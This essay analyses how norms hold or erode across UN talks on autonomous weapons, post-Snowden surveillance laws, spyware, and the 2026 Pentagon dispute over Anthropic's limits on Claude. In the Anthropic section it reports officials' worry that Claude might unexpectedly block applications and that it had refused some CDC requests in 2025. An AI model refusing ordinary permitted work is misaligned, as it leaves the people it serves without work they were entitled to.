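According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2018 most states in the group called for a binding treaty, and many called for a political declaration. Stop Killer Robots (2018) complained that the group could recommend only that it keep exploring options because of the consensus rule.

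The group did agree on ten guiding principles that year. It added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019, when the CCW's members endorsed the whole list. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted these principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. The principles do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

The 2021 Review Conference also failed to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed consensus decision-making, the lack of a common purpose and the lack of deadlines, and concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty. In 2023 members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

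By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was fairly detailed and contained a provisional definition of an autonomous weapon, but the group had agreed that no part was final until the whole text was. The draft became weaker at the last session, in September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

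By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that 70 of them were parties to the CCW. That was more than Article 8 requires, although a state that favours negotiations in general might not vote for a particular proposal. The supporters took their case to the Review Conference, where they needed every state party to agree.

### Votes in the General Assembly

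No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The resolutions are not binding and call for reports and further talks, so a government commits itself to very little by voting for them.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly | Positions of leading states |
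|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | United States for; Russia and India against; China and Israel abstained |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | United States for; Russia against; China, India and Israel abstained |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | United States and Russia against |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted for the 2026 resolution. The trend is flat, although campaigners understandably present such totals as growing support. The committee counted 164 votes in favour in 2023 and fewer in 2024 and 2025. Much of the variation comes from attendance. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the full Assembly in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which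 recorded votes in favour only in the Assembly.

The change in the American vote is more informative. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one of 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. It also opposed two related resolutions that the committee approved in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The one on military AI in general passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the one on AI in nuclear command and control passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

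### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States had earlier tried to lead with its own text on this subject. The Political Declaration of 2023 asks states to review the legality of weapons, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not binding and no body monitors it, so an administration can abandon it without formally withdrawing. The votes of 2025 are a better guide to current American policy than the declaration.

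The REAIM summits on military AI went much the same way. The Netherlands and South Korea started them so governments could discuss the subject outside the CCW, and each of the three has produced a voluntary text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Declined |
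| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 states attending | Declined | Declined |

Support therefore fell by about two fifths when neither of the two leading military powers endorsed the text. Their refusal may have influenced others, but the Spanish text was also more concrete than its predecessors, and governments that were happy to endorse "responsible" AI may have hesitated over actual practices. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it without the United States, so close American allies did not simply follow Washington.

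### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would agree to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

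The dispute began the week before, over the terms on which observers could speak. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Løvold reports that at two smaller CCW meetings, Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the observer session would have to stop. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over observers' statements. The United States and Britain also objected to the conditions. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

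*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia did the same on the opening day of the Review Conference. The other parties got around the veto by talking informally, but this kept out the EU and other observers. A dispute about Ukraine had thus excluded campaigners and independent experts from the discussion of autonomous weapons before it had properly started. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's account of the week.

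The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had urged delegates in a video message to negotiate a binding text with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding text.

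The majority's proposal then lost one element after another. Løvold recorded the changes:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
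| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling its legal force |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappears |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty outside the CCW, so is not a neutral witness, but other reports of the outcome agree. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says negotiators announced the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

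Under the decision, the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under the law of war, and an expert group will report in 2028. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which called for drafting elements of an instrument rather than the instrument itself. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. If the group does finish a text, a later CCW meeting would still have to adopt it as a protocol, again by consensus, so every opponent has at least two more opportunities to block it.

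Supporters accepted this because they feared getting no agreement at all. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that failure would be "terrible for the United Nations". Negotiators told NPR that the deal at least showed that UN disarmament diplomacy still worked. The ICRC regretted the deal. Under consensus, the state that cares least about reaching an agreement has the most influence over its wording, and Russia had shown on the first morning that it was willing to go without one.

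Russia took most of the public blame, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Britain and South Korea had endorsed the A Coruña principles nine months earlier, so a government can support human control as a voluntary standard and still oppose making it law.

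### The case against a treaty

Opponents argue that existing law is enough, a position Russia has long held. A new treaty could even do harm if it banned weapons that turned out to be more accurate than soldiers. But existing law does not settle how long a commander's judgment stays valid, which weakens the claim that it is enough. Opponents who sincerely believe that claim should have little objection to writing down what existing law requires. American and Russian pressure in Geneva for a text that would "clarify" or "codify" is consistent with that belief. The removal of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" is harder to reconcile with it, since the law of war consists largely of prohibitions and restrictions.

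Another objection is that it is too early to define autonomous weapons. This argument was strong in 2014, when few people could point to such a weapon, and it still has some force. A treaty covering any system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention would include the automatic air defences that navies have used for decades. If the treaty exempts those, lawyers have to distinguish a missile interceptor from a munition that hunts vehicles. China's position shows how much depends on the wording. Since 2018 it has said that it favours banning fully autonomous weapons, but its definition includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

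India voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing in part that a treaty was premature and that the Assembly would duplicate the CCW's work. The difficulty of defining the weapons is a poor reason to refuse to negotiate, though it will probably slow the talks. States usually settle definitions by negotiating, and the expert group had already provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons.

The third objection, that a rival could sign the treaty and cheat, is the hardest to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell whether a human controls a drone by looking at it, and an army can change the software after they leave. A government with independent courts and inquisitive journalists would probably have to comply, while a secretive one might not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the position of governments at A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", in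 which nobody wants to accept limits that an adversary ignores.

Supporters can reply that most of the law of war has the same problem. No inspector checks in advance whether a pilot will spare a hospital, yet the United States does not propose to abolish the rule that protects hospitals. Such rules work partly through training, military courts and officers' reluctance to commit crimes. This reply is persuasive for a ban on weapons that attack people indiscriminately, which armies have little use for, but less so for limits on a weapon that could decide a battle, because a side that complied would be at a serious disadvantage if its enemy cheated. The objection also gives the United States and Russia different reasons for refusing from those of Israel or Britain, whose likely enemies may never join a treaty, whatever it says.

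### What 98 supporters are worth

One reading of this record is that the norm is getting stronger without the leading states. Campaigners counted 76 supporters in early September and 98 in mid-November. They may not have asked exactly the same question each time, but support clearly grew. Ninety-eight is about half of the UN's members, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest is usually necessary for a norm to reach its tipping point. The opponents still take part in drafting the rule, even as they contest its form.

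On a less hopeful reading, the supporters are the states with the least to give up. The governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva include major arms producers and several that are fighting, or expect to fight, well-equipped enemies. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which have more urgent worries about Russia than most of the 166 states that voted in favour, abstained in the Assembly's 2024 vote. The two military AI resolutions of 2025 also fit this reading, since the one on a particular function, nuclear command, received 51 fewer votes in favour than the one on military AI in general.

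Some supporters do not fit this description. Stop Killer Robots notes that the states ready to negotiate include some that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Pakistan, which operates armed drones and has a much larger rival in India, told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan's support may be self-interested, since it would benefit from a treaty that restrained India's more advanced industry, but Pakistan would still be bound by the same treaty.

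The American record also fits poorly with the theory that a state's position follows from its weapons. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, with the same arms industry and the same rivals but a new administration. The earlier votes committed the United States to little, so they do not prove that the Biden administration, which also preferred voluntary rules, would have accepted a treaty. But the reversal suggests that a leading state's refusal can be one government's policy rather than a permanent position.

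The two readings differ on what supporters will do once support requires them to give something up. If the norm is strengthening, some of the 98 should turn down weapons they could afford, publish limits on their own forces or keep backing a treaty after they acquire the technology. If they have backed it only because they had nothing to lose, their support should fade as the weapons become cheaper. Armed drones reached more than 50 states once Turkey made them cheap, so many of these governments may face that choice before the expert group reports in 2028. Support has grown, but mostly among states that have not yet had to give anything up, and so far it has not changed the conduct of the states that would use the weapons first.

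## Contracts and domestic law: AI-enabled surveillance

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have no counterpart for surveillance. No treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and governments rarely promise to give it up, even when they condemn rivals for it. The 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does forbid "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but the United States maintains that the Covenant does not bind it outside American territory. Most of the effective limits are domestic and mainly protect a state's own citizens and residents.

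A precedent in surveillance tends to spread through documents and products. A government writes a clause into one contract and its other suppliers accept it, a court approves a practice and agencies rely on the ruling, or a company sells a system abroad along with training to run it. There is seldom a public claim that foreign governments could reject, and the people under surveillance usually don't know about the practice.

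The need for labour used to limit surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Few states could afford that. AI can now transcribe calls, match faces and combine purchased records, so surveillance needs far fewer people. Laws that relied on mass surveillance being expensive therefore protect people less than they did.

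### Snowden and the legalisation of bulk collection

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents. They showed that a secret court had ordered the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls, including the numbers and times but not the content. They also described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained messages from companies such as Google and Facebook, and Tempora, through which the British agency GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables. Later reports described American spying on the leaders of Brazil and Germany.

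Those two countries sponsored a General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2013. It affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and called on states to review their surveillance laws. The United States and its closest intelligence partners had first negotiated weaker wording. An early draft suggested that surveillance abroad could itself violate human rights, while the final version only expressed concern about its effect on those rights.

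Many states did review their laws, but most of them ended up authorising bulk collection and adding safeguards.

| Where | New restrictions | New or renewed powers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015 | Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Judges must approve the most intrusive warrants | A 2016 act expressly authorises bulk interception and bulk hacking |
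| France | A new commission oversees the intelligence services | A 2015 law lets algorithms scan network traffic for signs of terrorism |
| Germany | The Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that basic rights also protect foreigners abroad | A 2016 law authorised interception of foreigners' communications; a 2021 revision kept the power under closer oversight |
| European Court of Human Rights | In 2021 it found that Britain's earlier safeguards were inadequate | In the same judgment it accepted bulk interception in principle |

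Before 2013, governments mostly practised bulk collection in secret, so they contributed little to any rule about it. After Snowden's disclosures that year, several democracies defended it in statutes and in court, which gives other states a respectable model to cite. The American example is a poor explanation for this change, because Britain and France already had their own programmes and the French law followed the January 2015 attacks in Paris. The disclosures probably influenced the form of the new laws, especially their safeguards, more than the decision to keep collecting.

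### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Where the law does not cover a new technique, a supplier's terms may be the only written limit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in place.

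In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the weapons uses it had ruled out, an objection that better technology could remove. The surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it was much narrower than the UN resolution.

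In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, under the law, should decide how the armed forces operate. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can replace a president or Congress but not a software company's managers.

Officials also had practical reasons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's view that both prohibitions had considerable grey areas, that negotiating individual uses was unworkable, and that Claude might unexpectedly block an application. The commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Emil Michael, the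 under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

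The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limits on Claude's use than about a planned programme.

An "any lawful use" clause limits surveillance only as far as the law does. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that existing law on mass surveillance does not contemplate AI, and that the Pentagon can already collect information ranging from social media posts to concealed carry permits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location history from a phone company, yet federal agencies have bought location data from brokers without one. An agency could buy several such datasets, use AI to merge them into profiles of millions of people,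 and consider each step lawful. Under the clause, the executive branch's own lawyers are the first to decide whether such uses are lawful, and they usually do so in private. These lawyers have interpreted legal terms very broadly before, including the word "imminent".

### The sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

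On the day of the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The government later narrowed the ban on contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not even stop them from using it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

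Claude was hard to remove quickly. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert) cites press reports that American forces relied on it in Iran hours after the ban. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael thought that, regardless of the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake.

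### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress gave the appeals court in Washington exclusive jurisdiction over cases under one of them.

| | District court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
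| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Free speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | Rejected |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and broken the statute. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

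Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined this claim. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The administration was also exploring how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, against cyber threats while it defended the designation in court. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) calls this "an awkward needle to thread". Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

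The appeals court gave the Pentagon's judgment much more weight. In April it declined to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in September the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations.

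The judges disagreed about whether a supplier has to intend harm. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, so a company that openly enforces its licence terms can count as such a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that way. CCIA, a technology industry association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is understandable because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do.

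The two rulings are less contradictory than the headlines suggested, since only the statute in the California case requires an "adversary", but they conflict over whether the government was punishing speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. At the start of December, Anthropic had won against one designation, while the other remained in force.

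### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions. Its contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", but the company also announced limits close to Anthropic's. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It said it would verify compliance by running the models only in the cloud, behind safety software it controls, and not on devices in the field that could steer a weapon.

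Critics concentrated on the word "lawful". The first version of the contract relied partly on existing Pentagon policies, and Fortune (2026) quotes an objection that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing them. Within days OpenAI negotiated a new clause, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), that forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers personal data that the government buys, which the first version apparently did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the department had affirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. The Intercept (2026), however, wrote that the company's changing messages raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

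Tech Policy Press asks how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance applies to information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally. If an analyst searches the purchased location records of ten million people for a few foreign agents, the software processes everyone's movements, but the government can argue that it is deliberately tracking only the agents.

By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's xAI. DW reports that the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in July that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails",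 so outsiders can't tell whether the other seven companies negotiated anything like OpenAI's additional clause.

### Whether the dispute set a precedent

Hiebert says the Pentagon's decision to move on created "an alarming precedent". Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, predicted a race to the bottom among companies and a similar effect in rival countries.

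American companies had begun loosening their limits on military use before the sanctions on Anthropic. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025. Hegseth's order on contract terms also came seven weeks before the sanctions. Money and competition, rather than the Anthropic case, explain most of this shift.

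The sanctions may still discourage a company from changing course. A supplier that refuses a clause normally risks one contract, but Anthropic also risked its sales to other agencies and to every military contractor. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. However, the Pentagon accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's additional clause a few days after it punished Anthropic for insisting on one. A company may be able to keep some limits if it negotiates quietly and lets the government make the final decision on what is lawful.

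The effect on American law is more definite. The September ruling is a legal precedent, and the Pentagon can cite it against the next supplier unless the full court overturns it.

There is much less evidence of influence on foreign governments. China does not need an American example, because its 2017 intelligence law already requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take this form in Europe. But the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so contracts and national law also set many of the limits on European armed forces' use of AI. The claim about foreign governments would become convincing if a democracy threatened one of its suppliers in a similar dispute and cited the US example, but no clear case has emerged.

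### Spyware: a leading state restrains itself, then relaxes

Commercial spyware is hacking software that companies sell to governments, and it can give the buyer access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone. Governments have used the best-known product, Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists, opposition politicians and activists. The United States at first set a precedent for restraint. In March 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk to the United States or that foreign governments had misused against dissidents or Americans. The order did not restrict the agencies' own hacking tools. It was partly self-defence, because officials believed that spyware had targeted at least 50 American government staff abroad.

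Other states followed to some extent. That month, ten countries joined an American statement against the misuse of spyware, and more than 20 had signed by the end of Biden's term. In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, which brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss the spyware trade. In April 2025, 21 states endorsed its voluntary code of practice, which calls on them to oversee their own use and control exports. Israel, the most important supplier, did not endorse it. The states that did included Greece and Hungary, although both had faced spyware scandals at home.

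American practice then loosened. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, and the Biden White House paused it for review. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, seven months after WhatsApp reported that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. In December 2025, the Treasury removed sanctions from three people linked to Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware.

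Neither decision required the administration to revoke the 2023 order. The order depends on an official's judgment of how risky a product is, so the government can relax it by judging the risk differently. The Paragon case is not a simple reversal, though, because an agency under Biden signed the contract.

### Who sells surveillance and who buys it

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries (Huawei alone supplied at least 50), and American companies supplied 32. Many countries bought from both. Liberal democracies were the most likely to use AI surveillance, at 51 percent, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies.

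These figures count a city's traffic cameras and a system for tracking dissidents in the same way, so they measure who has the technology rather than who abuses it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, looks more closely at facial recognition and counts 201 Chinese export deals and 128 American ones. It finds that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest, and finds no similar pattern in American sales.

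Spyware comes from different sellers. Feldstein and Brian Kot found in 2023 that at least 74 governments, 30 of them democracies, had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Of these governments, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

The data are several years old and miss secret deals, but they don't support the idea that surveillance technology spreads mainly from China to autocracies. They also suggest that buyers respond to conditions at home. A government that fears protests has a reason to buy cameras whatever Washington does, which would explain the link with unrest.

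### The yardstick applied

| Practice | Do other states do it more? | Do they defend it as legitimate? | Do objections weaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | More states authorise it openly; its true extent is secret | Yes, in statutes and in court | Partly; courts now ask mainly for safeguards |
| Commercial spyware | At least 74 governments had bought spyware or phone forensics by 2023 | They defend use against crime and terrorism but usually deny abuse | Not generally, but the United States has eased some measures |
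| AI surveillance of public places | Yes, in democracies and autocracies | Yes, usually as policing | Mixed; the EU has restricted some uses |
| "Any lawful use" contracts | No clear case outside the United States | The US government does | No; a court, senators and AI company employees have objected |

Bulk interception comes closest to norm erosion, if the norm is that governments should not collect whole populations' communications. If the norm is only that surveillance needs a legal basis and independent oversight, that norm became more precise after 2013. Spyware looks more like a case of states violating a norm they still recognise, since governments accused of hacking journalists rarely claim a right to do so.

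Nearly all the American limits also protect only citizens or residents. Anthropic's prohibition covered Americans, OpenAI's clause covers "U.S. persons and nationals", and the 2015 reform dealt with a programme that collected Americans' phone records. In an important contrast, the German Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling also protects foreigners abroad. If other states copy the American terms, each will protect its own people and leave everyone else's data open to collection.

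## When a breach strengthens the norm instead

Brazil and Germany sponsored the 2013 UN resolution on digital privacy after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. A breach can therefore lead to a clearer rule if people find out about it and object. In the threshold model of how breaches spread, such a reaction would raise other governments' thresholds, so the breach might not spread further.

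The process begins when a breach draws attention to the norm. Newspapers seldom report that a state has respected a norm, but they can keep a scandal on their front pages for weeks and quote critics who explain what the norm forbids. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, argues that campaigners are more likely to take up an issue that already gets attention, partly because they expect a better chance of success. Attention also affects how many people hear the kind of argument that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think can strengthen a norm.

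In April 2004, news broke that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Google searches for the Arabic word for "torture" rose to a level they have not reached since. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) describes how Arab governments condemned the United States for methods they used on their own prisoners. Activists in Jordan, Yemen and elsewhere used the outcry to criticise torture at home. Arab leaders seem to have learned from this, because they gave much less publicity to new reports of American torture in 2014.

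### Experiments on American racism

Gruffydd-Jones tested this effect in China with two online survey experiments. One group read a neutral paragraph about minorities around the world, and another read about discrimination in the United States, including arbitrary arrests of African Americans and Muslims. Everyone then rated how serious discrimination was in their own country and said whether they supported a ban on discrimination, preferential access to education for minorities, and anti-discrimination training at work. In *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) used the same texts in India and Britain.

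| Country and date | People surveyed | Support for minority rights (scale of 1 to 4) | Perceived discrimination at home (scale of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 409 | Up 0.14 | Up 5 |
| China, 2019 | 974 | Up about 0.1 | Up almost 7 |
| India, July 2019 | 1,313 | Down 0.12 | Down 5 |
| Britain, March 2020 | 426 | Not asked | Up 5.7 |
| Britain, September 2020 | 455 | Not asked | No effect |

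In the 2019 survey, reading about American racism raised the share of Chinese readers with a negative view of the United States from 59 to 69 percent, and the share reporting the strongest patriotism from 66 to 75 percent. But it also made them more critical of their own country, which is awkward for the Chinese government. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, publishes almost twice as many stories about American racism in the four weeks after the United States criticises human rights in China. In April 2022, during the Shanghai lockdown, state media promoted a hashtag about America's human rights deficit. Users turned it into a protest against conditions in China, and it drew more than 580 million views in one night.

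These effects are small. A rise of 0.1 is about 3 percent of the scale's range. Some people who read a critical text may also have given a more respectable answer without changing their minds. A similar text about Iran had weaker effects, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiments do not establish that an American breach has an unusually strong effect.

In India the same text had the opposite effect, lowering the share of people who wanted discrimination to be illegal from 79 to 72.2 percent. The belief that India had a problem with discrimination fell especially sharply among those who strongly liked the United States. These people may have taken American conduct as a guide to what is acceptable, as theories of precedent predict. But this cannot fully explain the contrast with China, because Indians who disliked the United States did not become more critical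 of discrimination at home.

Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the effect depends on how much people already discuss the issue. Chinese censors suppress most discussion of minority rights, so news from America brings up a subject that people rarely encounter. Indian newspapers cover minority rights constantly, and the survey followed an election in which a divisive citizenship bill was a central issue. People there already had opinions and did not need reminding of the norm.

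The British surveys tested this explanation. The first took place before a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when few Britons named race as a major national issue. The second took place a few months afterwards, and everyone in it also read a text about discrimination in Britain. The American text raised concern in the first survey. It had no average effect in the second, but liberals' estimate of discrimination in Britain rose by 5.3 points and conservatives' fell by 7.1. Those changes would cancel out if there were about 57 liberals for every 43 conservatives. An average effect of zero can therefore hide a norm becoming a partisan issue.

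The explanation is plausible but unproven, because both the news and the survey text changed between the two British surveys. They also measured only how much discrimination people think exists, and a person can think it is common without wanting a law against it.

### Denials, excuses and rebuttals

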